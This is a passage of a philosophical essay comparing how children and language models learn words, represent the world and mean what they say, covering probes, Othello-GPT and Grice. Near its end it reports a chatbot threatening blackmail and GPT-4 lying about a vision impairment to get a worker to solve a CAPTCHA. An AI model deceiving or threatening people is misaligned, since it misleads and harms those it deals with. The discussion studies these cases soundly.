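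Informing is also rare outside the laboratory, where early communication is mostly sharing and requesting. Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026), in *Growing Communicators*, analysed an hour of home video for each of 47 toddlers aged 13, 18 or 23 months. When the toddlers started an exchange with a gesture, they shared interest or emotion half the time and requested something 40 per cent of the time. They sought information or help in 8.3 per cent of cases and gave information in only 1.7 per cent. The low rate of informing doesn't contradict the experiments, because a parent at home may seldom need to know something that only the toddler has noticed.

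Infants also grasp what speech is for before they can say much. Martin and colleagues (2012) showed 12-month-olds a woman who preferred one of two objects but could no longer reach it. When she spoke a nonsense word to someone else, the infants expected that person to hand her the object she preferred. They didn't expect this when she coughed.

### Working out what a word stands for

To learn a new word, a child has to work out what the speaker is talking about, which may not be what the child is looking at. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested when infants can do this. An experimenter gave new toys made-up names in front of 48 infants. Sometimes the experimenter named the toy that the infant was looking at, and sometimes looked at a different toy and named that one. Half of the infants then heard questions such as "Where's the peri?"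 The other half were asked which toy they liked, to check that infants weren't just choosing their favourites. When the experimenter and infant had been looking at different toys, only infants aged 18 to 19 months linked the name to the toy the experimenter had looked at.

In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) explain how a child can build on such guesses using two skills that the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls intention reading and pattern finding. A child hears "bear gone" as her stuffed bear disappears, and guesses that the whole phrase means that the bear has disappeared. Later she hears "ball gone" as a ball rolls out of sight. By comparing the two phrases, she can work out what "bear" and "ball" stand for, and that "gone" goes with things that disappear. When someone holds out a hand and says "gimme bear", knowing "bear"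 helps her guess what "gimme" means.

A child's guesses about how to use a phrase can be wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish two-year-old who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("good weekend") when they parted at the day-care centre. The child started saying it at home before leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The phrase was wrong, but the child had understood that people say something when they leave.

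### Noticing mistakes and correcting them

At 16 months, infants look longer at a person who gives a familiar object the wrong name than at one who gives it the right name. Koenig and Echols found this in an experiment that Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi (2021) model in *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning*. The infants didn't look longer at a loudspeaker that gave the wrong name. If they were reacting only to an unusual combination of sound and object, the source of the sound shouldn't have mattered, so they apparently expected people to get names right. However, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, point out that looking times can't show whether infants are predicting what someone will do or judging what she ought to do.

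Older children use mistakes to decide whom to believe. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who named objects correctly and another who named them incorrectly. Both speakers then named objects the children had never seen. Children who had consistently identified the reliable or unreliable speaker preferred the reliable speaker's names. In another experiment, by Corriveau and colleagues, three-year-olds avoided a speaker who had made mistakes, but didn't prefer an accurate speaker to one who had given no evidence of being accurate or inaccurate. They seemed to assume that speakers would be accurate, while four-year-olds trusted a speaker more for having been accurate. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that even three-year-olds still preferred the accurate speaker up to a week later.

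Children also correct other people. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite a 1982 study by Pea in which two- and three-year-olds corrected adults who said things like "The dog is on the mat" when it wasn't. Three-year-olds can tell who is at fault when words and actions don't match. If a speaker wrongly describes what someone is doing, they object to the speaker. If the speaker has told that person what to do and she does something else, they object to her. So they already expect statements to match the facts and people's actions to match the instructions they are given.

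The best-known study of such protests is by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008). An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a new game called "daxing" and showed them another action that was a mistake. After the child had played, a puppet said it was going to dax and then did the wrong action. Many of the children explicitly corrected the puppet, and almost all protested in some way. Later studies found that three-year-olds didn't protest if the puppet had said it was doing something else.

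Brinck (2015), in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules*, objects that these experiments test whether children understand what counts as playing a game, which is different from understanding a social norm. Suppose a footballer announces that he is going to score, then sits down behind the ball. He has failed to score, but he hasn't broken a norm about how to score, as he would by pushing the goalkeeper over before kicking the ball in. Brinck thinks the puppet is like the footballer who sits down. The children first responded by showing it how to dax, and they may have become angry only because it kept ignoring them.

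Schmidt and Rakoczy report some evidence against this reading. Children treat members of their own group and outsiders alike when someone uses an ineffective tool, but not when someone breaks a convention. If children only wanted to explain the game, they would have at least as much reason to correct an outsider. Brinck is still right that correcting a puppet isn't the same as holding it to an obligation. In another study Brinck discusses, pairs of children received conflicting instructions for sorting objects. Three-year-olds insisted that "this goes here", while older children more often said "you must", and seven-year-olds could agree on a new rule. The seven-year-olds look more like Sellars's full members of a linguistic community, who can help make new standards.

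The simpler ability may be enough for learning words, though. A child who says "that's not daxing" can tell the difference between what counts as doing something and what somebody happened to do. She needs to make the same distinction to see that calling a horse a dog is a mistake.

Parents correct children's language too, often without saying that anything was wrong. In 2003 Chouinard and Clark analysed recordings of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults rephrased sentences that contained errors more often than they repeated sentences that didn't. For example, if a child says "I falled", a parent might reply, "You fell? Where?" The child can tell that both versions mean the same thing, so the difference must be in how to say it. The children sometimes repeated the corrected version, and they rejected it if the parent had misunderstood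 them.

### When a child and a model call a horse a dog

Suppose a two-year-old sees a horse from the car, points and says "Dog!" Her father looks and says, "Yes, it's a horse. Look how big it is." His "yes" responds to her attempt to get him to look, and "it's a horse" corrects her word. If he had instead started talking about a dog on the pavement, she could have kept pointing at the horse until he saw it.

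She now has to learn a new word and stop using "dog" for horses. Children tend to assume that each thing has only one name, so she may resist. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (2026) explains that they are more willing to set this assumption aside for a speaker they trust. She would probably accept "horse" more readily from her father than from someone who had just called a cat a spoon.

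Suppose a model early in pretraining reaches the sentence "She saddled the horse". After "She saddled the", it gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "horse" only 0.02. The error is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, and the training procedure adjusts weights throughout the network to make "horse" slightly more likely in that position. The correction comes from the text, so whatever the writer wrote counts as correct. If the writer had jokingly written "She saddled the dog", the procedure would have made "dog" more likely instead. It does not adjust for how reliable the writer usually is, though developers filter out some bad sources, and a model can learn that some kinds of text contain more jokes than others.

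Post-training is more like what the father does. If the model says a photograph of a horse shows a dog, a rater can give the answer a low score because it's false. The father also supplied the right word, which a score doesn't do, but developers can train the model on a corrected answer as well. A user's correction, like the one about the capital of Australia, usually lasts only as long as the conversation, while the girl can remember "horse" the next time she sees one.

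Language models also learn from far more language than children do. Kodner, Payne and Heinz write in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children hear at most about ten million words a year. At around three, most know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of their language. By five, a child has heard perhaps 50 million words. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which is well over 100,000 times as much, even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words. Training also corrects the model on every token, while the girl's parents let many of her mistakes pass.

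Models can correct people, as children can. If a user uploads a picture of a horse and calls it a dog, a chatbot will often tell her she is wrong. But developers have to work against the chatbot's sycophancy, while two-year-olds contradict adults without needing a reward.

The girl in the car wanted her father to see the horse, and she succeeded even though she used the wrong word. During pretraining, the model has no listener whose attention it could want. Post-training rewards it for how raters respond, but this doesn't show that it wants those responses.

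### Training models on what a child hears and sees

Some researchers train models on an amount of data closer to what a child gets. If these models learn what children learn, some of the differences between the child and the chatbot may not matter much for learning words.

In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head from time to time between the ages of six and 25 months. The recordings covered about one per cent of the time he was awake. The network learned to match what was in view with the words people were saying. When it had to choose which of four pictures went with a word, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So a learner can pick up some words for visible things without pointing at anything or working out what a speaker intends.

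The network had no interests of its own, but it was helped by the child's, which shaped its data. He turned his head towards things that interested him, and his parents often talked about what he was looking at. The network could not use a speaker's gaze. If a parent named a toy that was out of view, the network would have treated the name as evidence about whatever the camera showed, a mistake that Baldwin's 18-month-olds avoided. A later project, BabyView, collected hundreds of hours of better video from more families. Models trained on it improved with more data, but did worse than models trained on carefully chosen collections of images.

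The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train models on no more text than a child might encounter. Teams can use up to 100 million words, or ten million in a smaller version. A typical test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical version of it, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. In 2023, the first year, some entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' own models. The organisers later added a track in which models learn by interacting with a teacher model. By 2026, models trained on this much text still performed worse than people.

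Even a perfect score on these tests would be hard to interpret. Kodner, Payne and Heinz warn that models can get answers right by using accidental clues in the test sentences. The tests also mostly concern grammar, so a model could pass all of them without being able to tell someone where an object is.

Beuls and Van Eecke instead build learners that acquire language by using it. In one kind of experiment, a tutor program asks a learner program about a picture of coloured shapes, then gives it the right answer. The learner works backwards to find a series of operations that would produce the answer, such as finding the red cubes and counting them. It treats these operations as the meaning of the question, then compares questions to find reusable parts, much as the child did with "bear gone" and "ball gone".

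The learner's words are therefore connected to a task from the start. But the researchers choose the task and supply the basic operations, and a few coloured shapes are much simpler than a kitchen. The experiment shows that a machine can learn meanings through interaction, but not that it wants to tell the tutor anything. Beuls and Van Eecke also attribute language models' difficulties with human-like reasoning to training on text. This was more convincing about the models of the time, because later models reason much better, although they still don't learn the way children do. The argument that children's interactions help them learn from so little language still looks strong.

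### Does a different route lead to a different skill?

Kodner, Payne and Heinz compare using language models to explain human language with using aeroplanes to explain how birds fly. They argue that an artificial system can do what a natural one does without showing how the natural one does it. But aeroplanes do fly, so the comparison also counts against any quick argument that models lack skill with language.

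The linguists Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic about what models can teach us. In a paper that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with replies from other researchers, they argue that linguists should take the success of language models seriously as evidence about language and how it can be learned. One of their reasons is the contravariance principle, the idea that harder problems have fewer solutions. If this is right, a child and a network that both learn something as difficult as a human language are likely to have something in common.

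The principle is useful here only if the child and the model are solving the same problem. Learning a language from 100 million words may be a very different problem from learning it from 30 trillion, since a learner with far more data can succeed with methods that would never work for a child. In their 2026 reply, *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt argue that models do worse than formal linguistic theory at explaining both what human languages are like and how children's language develops.

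Children don't simply reproduce the language they hear or see. Singleton and Newport studied a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language from parents who had learned it late and used parts of it inconsistently. His signing was more regular than theirs. Models often copy such inconsistencies, which is good evidence that they learn differently from children. But adults often fail to regularise a new language too, and nobody concludes that they can't understand it. So learning differently from children doesn't show that a learner can't understand a language.

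Whether a learner acquires words or motives first doesn't settle the matter either. Someone might memorise Swahili phrases from a recording before she has anyone to say them to. When she later uses one to tell a stranger that he has dropped his keys, she means it as much as a native speaker would. But she wanted to tell people things long before she learned any Swahili. Her example shows that people can learn words before they have an occasion to use them, but it doesn't show that learning words can produce the motive for using them.

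The order does affect our evidence about whether a speaker wants to help. By the time a child can say "It's under the table", we have seen her point things out to people who were looking for them, so we have a reason apart from her words to think she wants to help. A chatbot can write the same sentence because people who wanted to help wrote sentences like it. To find out whether the chatbot itself wants to help, we need evidence from its inner states, or from how it acts when helping someone would require something other than writing such sentences.

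## Whether a model's inner states represent the world

Researchers can examine a language model much more closely than they can examine a child. They can record every number the network computes as it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and see what it writes next. This lets them look for something in the model that represents a horse or the user's friend, and not just the words people use about them.

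### What makes a state a representation

The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but they don't represent it to the tree, because the tree doesn't use them. Most philosophers who try to explain representation in scientific terms therefore require more than information. As Millière and Buckner explain, a state represents a feature only if it carries information about that feature, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

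Error is the hardest of these to explain. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would represent flies or bees, so it could never be wrong. The usual answer appeals to the state's function. Frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so it is mistaken when a bee triggers it. Training could give a model's states functions in a similar way, by keeping the ones that help the model succeed.

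Grammatical number shows how researchers check each condition. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model has to treat the subject as plural. Researchers run the model on many sentences, labeled by whether the subject is singular or plural, and record its activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations alone whether the subject is plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

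The model might still not use this information. To find out, researchers erase it from the activations and leave everything else unchanged. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the models got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can also change the information. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest giving a model "I ate these" and editing its state for "these" from plural to singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that state.

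Now suppose the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural, the model's inner state may have caused the mistake. Researchers can change the state to singular and run the model again. If it writes "is", the original error probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject. But calling this misrepresentation also requires a theory on which the state's function is to track whether the subject is singular or plural, because a state that merely helps cause the verb can't be right or wrong.

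A sceptic can accept all of this, because grammatical number is a feature of language. It is harder to show that a model trained on text represents anything outside the text.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

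In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the network learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers trained the network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

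Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but slightly more complex ones cut the error to 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so the probes weren't working out the board from the moves by themselves.

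To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified, say, a white disc on E6 as black. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have drawn on unedited information from earlier in the game. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even if they were illegal on the real one. This also worked for positions that no legal game could reach.

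*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells an analogy of Li's. A crow outside a window hears two friends calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find that seeds on its perch are laid out to match the board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow returns and calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would then be hard to believe that the crow was just repeating sounds.

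However, a complex probe can find things that a system doesn't represent. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model with no variable for jet streams. A clever classifier could still detect jet streams in its calculations, but nobody would say that the climate model understands them. Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight, add up the results and check whether the total is above zero:

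w · x + b > 0

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black pieces from white ones. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs to tell "mine" from "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and these probes identified almost every square correctly. The network had represented the board in a simple way that the researchers hadn't thought of at first. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that all seven learned similar features of the board.

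Later work showed that Othello-GPT calculates the board in different ways in different situations, apparently using a large collection of local rules. One rule, for example, updates particular squares only if a player has just moved to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common towards the end. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board.

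This is compatible with the earlier findings, because the network uses the local rules to work out which squares belong to whom. A pupil who multiplies by using a different trick for each number still gets the right products, but hasn't grasped what multiplication is and might fail when none of the tricks applies. There is also no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to choose between them, though it learned from random games, where looking ahead wouldn't have helped.

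### Models trained on ordinary text

The Othello experiments show that learning to predict a sequence can produce a representation of the situation that produced it. They don't show that this happens with ordinary text, which leaves a lot out, often contradicts itself, and describes a world without the fixed rules of a game.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros with a single 1, labeled with a word for the 1's position. After seeing examples of only north and east, the model could also label positions to the south and west. It still succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. The model had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and could apply the whole system after seeing part of it.

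In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes on Llama-2 to predict where places are and when events happened. When plotted, the predicted locations look like a map of the world. This is good evidence that the model has geographical information, but by itself it doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer questions.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the steps between a prompt and a reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. Nobody has found this kind of planning in Othello-GPT. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. It used many of the same inner features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and chose the language in a later step. These steps would serve no purpose in a table of common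 word sequences.

Activation oracles, a method from 2026, are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They have detected bad behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. They can't replace interventions, though, since an oracle could give a plausible answer about information that the model being studied never uses.

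### How training could connect a state to the world

A state in a model might become active whenever a text is about horses, and help the model continue the text. Its function could be to track horses, or only to track the word "horse" and the words that go with it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière discuss this version of Harnad's grounding problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for carrying that information.

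A model can get information about the world through other people, just as a person can learn the name of someone they have never met. Its training text carries information about horses because people who had seen horses wrote it.

Selection is harder, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Post-training can add a standard that depends on the world. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and training then makes such answers more likely. Training will tend to preserve states that carry information about the world, because they help the model give accurate answers. Tracking the facts becomes the function of these states, and they can fail at it. On this account, a model that gets Australia's capital wrong may be misrepresenting Australia, just as the frog misrepresents a bee.

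Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that pretraining can sometimes do the same. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can take fewer resources than memorising descriptions. They think this is most likely in areas with strict rules, such as Othello.

If *The Vector Grounding Problem* is right, a machine doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having one isn't enough. CLIP takes in photographs but was trained only to match them with captions, so its states may have no function beyond matching. In a robot called SayCan, a language model splits instructions into steps, but it never learned from whether the robot carried them out successfully, so gaining a body didn't change what its states are about. It would be different if training rewarded the model for what the robot achieved. A 2026 summary of the paper by the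 same researchers points to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training does connect what the robot sees and does with whether it succeeds.

They accept a strange consequence of their view. If someone filled an untrained network with random weights that happened to match those of a finished chatbot, the two would write exactly the same things, but the random network's states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. So to tell whether a model's states represent the world in this sense, we need to know how those states arose as well as how the model behaves.

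Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a small part of training determined whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are explaining what those states are about, not why the model is impressive, and that simple animals also have states that represent things.

A more serious problem is that ratings may only teach a model to say what raters will believe. The inner states that survive training might then have the function of tracking raters' beliefs, which are part of the world but not the part the model is talking about. This worry is weaker where a program checks the result, for instance by running code the model has written, because faulty code doesn't work even if every rater thinks it does.

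Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is a link to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Others have objected that a thermometer carries information about temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree about the thermometer, since they don't claim that representing something means understanding it. For example, some cells in the brain's visual areas represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

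Researchers have found states in language models that track the people and objects mentioned in a text and affect what the model writes next. A chatbot could have a state like this for the user's friend, even though she was presumably not in its training data. The state's only connection to her would be through what the user had said.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and think researchers have found mechanisms for each in models.

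Understanding a concept involves recognizing the same thing in different forms. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature, a direction in the space of possible activations, responded to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally says that it doesn't have one, but with the feature set this high it said, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

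A model that understands the state of the world connects concepts to form facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 reaches "basketball" by at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely. Beckmann and Queloz also credit Othello-GPT with this kind of understanding, because it updates its facts as the game goes on.

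Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. An example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

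When researchers examined the network, they found that it was turning each number into an angle on a circle and adding the angles, using identities such as:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so sums wrap around automatically. But on a single circle, answers close to the right one also score well. The network therefore used five circles on which the numbers went round at different speeds, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them. Training penalised large weights, and one general method incurred a smaller penalty than a long list of memorised sums.

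Large models are less tidy, and Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from rote memory to general rules. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 estimates the answer at around 92 while separately working out the last digit. Researchers have also found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but others that respond to the argument's content can override it. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid one that all apples are fruits. People make this kind of mistake too, but they can sometimes notice it and set the content aside.

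So a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A model could use a general rule for one sum and a shortcut for the next, and we would say it understood only the first. These findings also won't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires more than the right connections. Searle would have said that the circles gave the network no more understanding than his rulebook gave him.

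### Looking for beliefs

If a model had a state that marked sentences as true or false, researchers could compare what it says with what it believes. Several groups have trained probes to find such a state, using models' activations for true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested some of these probes on the negations of the same statements. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance.

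A probe that detected truth would classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. A probe that does worse than chance on negations is probably responding to something the two sentences share, such as being about the kind of fact found on Wikipedia. The probes' failure doesn't show that the models had no beliefs. A better model might not solve the problem, because the probe could still respond to the wrong property.

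Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state must meet to count as something like a belief. In the case of Australia's capital, they would work like this:

- **Accuracy.** The state should generally track the truth, about other capitals as well as Canberra.
- **Coherence.** It shouldn't mark both "Canberra is the capital" and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for other subjects, such as chemistry.
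- **Use.** Changing the state should change what the model says or does about Canberra.

According to Millière and Buckner, current methods don't meet this standard. But requiring uniformity may be too strict. If models are a mix of mechanisms, they might store facts about geography and chemistry in different ways, with no shared feature that marks them as true. A single probe would then fail even if the model had beliefs about both. Researchers would need to look for beliefs one subject at a time, and lies on untested subjects would be harder to detect.

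A model's confidence is also hard to measure. Keeling and Street argue that a model's reports of its confidence are unreliable because they come from the same probabilistic process as the rest of its text. Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this, because the spread of answers depends on settings that the user controls. The probability of the next token is also a poor guide, since it applies to a word and not to a claim. A model might give "Canberra" a low probability as the next word only because it was about to write "The capital is Canberra".

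### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is can usually tell whether a poem has one. In their 2025 paper *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found that this often isn't true of language models. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers found similar failures with concepts from game theory and psychology.

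They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways, so a student who misunderstands a concept will probably get some questions wrong. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it might pass the same exam without understanding the concept at all. The rhyme is a weak example because tokens don't show how words sound, but this doesn't explain the failures in game theory. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so these failures may no longer occur. The argument about exams still applies to any model, including those that now get top marks.

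Mathematical proof is a harder test than giving a definition, because every step depends on applying concepts correctly. Millière and Buckner report that models are getting better at advanced competition problems that call for valid step-by-step proofs, but that models that solve these problems can still fail at variations on trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A computer-checked proof of a previously unproved conjecture is better evidence than a competition answer, because the model had no proof to copy.

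Even a proof like that wouldn't show that the model applies the same concepts reliably without a checker, since the model can keep trying until the checker accepts a step. It would also be little evidence about grounding, because nobody learns what a prime number is by seeing one. By contrast, people know regret from their own lives, and no program can check a chatbot's claim that someone will regret confronting her friend.

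## Whether a model means something by what it says

A model might represent a medicine and its dangers without meaning anything when it writes a warning. Grice's *Meaning* argues that people mean something by their words only if they have certain intentions towards an audience. Philosophers disagree about whether models can have these intentions, and about whether people always need them.

### Grice's three conditions

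Suppose a customer who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a pharmacist for ibuprofen. The pharmacist says, "Don't take those together. You could bleed." On Grice's analysis, she means that the combination is dangerous if she intends:

1. her words to make the customer believe that it is dangerous;
2. the customer to recognise that she intends this;
3. that recognition to be part of the customer's reason for believing it.

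The first condition isn't enough. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect Smith. Jones wants the detective to believe something, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and the plan works only if the detective doesn't notice what Jones is trying to do.

Grice supports the third condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Someone could show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, or draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he had found it lying in the street, so the intentions of the person showing it make no difference. The drawing is no evidence that anything happened, so Mr X learns something from it only if he realises that whoever drew it is trying to tell him something. Grice concludes that a person can mean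 something by the drawing that she can't mean just by showing the photograph.

The pharmacist's warning works like the drawing, in that the customer believes it because the pharmacist says so. A user may believe the same warning from a chatbot for the same reason. But whether the chatbot meets Grice's conditions depends on what it intends, whatever the user assumes. A chatbot that wrote the warning only because such sentences usually follow such questions would meet none of the conditions. If training had given a chatbot the goal of making users aware of dangers, it might meet the first. To meet the other two, it would also need to represent the user as someone who can recognise its goal.

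### What people do in speaking

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several things people do when they speak. When the pharmacist utters a sentence with a certain meaning, she performs what Austin called a locutionary act. In saying it she warns the customer, which is an illocutionary act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists asserting, asking and threatening as others. If the warning persuades the customer to put the tablets back, the pharmacist has also performed a perlocutionary act. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that a speaker can warn someone just by saying the right words, provided the listener understands them, but can't guarantee that the warning will work.

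Austin also identified a more basic phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language with a particular grammar. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a speaker who says "Mbwa anabweka" (Swahili for "The dog barks") while knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The speaker performs a phatic act and says something true if the dog is barking, but doesn't know what they have said. If dust settled in the shape of the same sentence, there would be no phatic act, because grammar had nothing to do with how the dust fell.

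Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts, since there is good evidence that grammar guides what they write. Words keep their ordinary meanings in phatic acts, so a chatbot's words of warning have their usual English meaning, even if the chatbot neither understands them nor warns anyone. The argument also covers words such as "not" and "every", which a theory about how names refer leaves out.

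Green's argument won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however. Their imaginary language English* has the same grammar as English but different meanings, so sensitivity to grammar can't determine which of the two a model is using. Green needs something else to make the model's words English, and the obvious candidate is that the model learned them from texts by English speakers. That is a causal connection, so his argument works best alongside the causal theories he hopes to do without.

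### From causes to minds to meaning

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts that models' sentences have conventional meaning, and takes no stand on whether models have intentions. He argues only that they can't have intentions about other people's mental states:

1. A system that learns only which things tend to occur together can't learn what causes what, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
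2. Language models learn in this way and start with no such assumptions.
3. To understand minds is to know how mental states cause each other and cause behaviour.
4. So language models don't understand what a belief or an intention is.
5. Warning someone, like other speech acts, requires an intention about what the hearer will believe and recognise.
6. So language models can't warn anyone.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, where rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day between 1600 and 1836 if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Perhaps the prayers caused the rain. Or perhaps droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation fits both explanations. In Pearl's notation,

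P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

does not imply

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do" means that someone makes the prayer happen rather than just observing it. Tiehen imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. The chatbot could write "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments, but on his view it wouldn't be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might hear the words and respond.

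Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic about what models can learn about causes. The mathematics behind the first step is sound, but the second step is doubtful. Besides recording which things occur together, texts describe experiments and often state what caused what, as the study of the Murcia prayers does. Tiehen would reply that a model learns only how the word "cause" is associated with other words. But Pearl's result is about data that contain no information about interventions, and a library of medical trials contains a great deal of it.

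Post-training also lets models intervene. The developers of K2-Horizon, for example, rewarded it for acting successfully in settings such as a search engine. An agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again finds out the effect of an intervention, which is what the "do" in the formula stands for. This doesn't prove that agents understand causes, since reward can produce useful habits without understanding. Tiehen notes that Pearl thinks most animals can't reason about causes, though they act on the world all the time. But the second step is no longer true of many models, so the argument can't show that they are incapable of understanding causes or minds.

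Models also do well on tests of understanding other minds. In one test, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look for it in the original folder. It scored 93 per cent on questions with six layers of mental states, phrased like "I know that you believe that I want", compared with 82 per cent for people. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models and those with certain kinds of post-training are better at working out what a speaker implies, for example when someone praises only a colleague's punctuality.

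Tiehen replies that children have to infer mental states they can't see, while models can learn how the visible word "pain" goes with the visible word "crying". If models really understood minds, he would expect them to use this understanding all the time, by pleading, threatening and lying to get what they wanted. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but did nothing to carry out the threat. Tiehen accepts that if models regularly appeared to lie in pursuit of their goals, this would be much better evidence than any test.

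*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier, well-known possible example. GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Tiehen thinks popular accounts exaggerated how independently GPT-4 acted.

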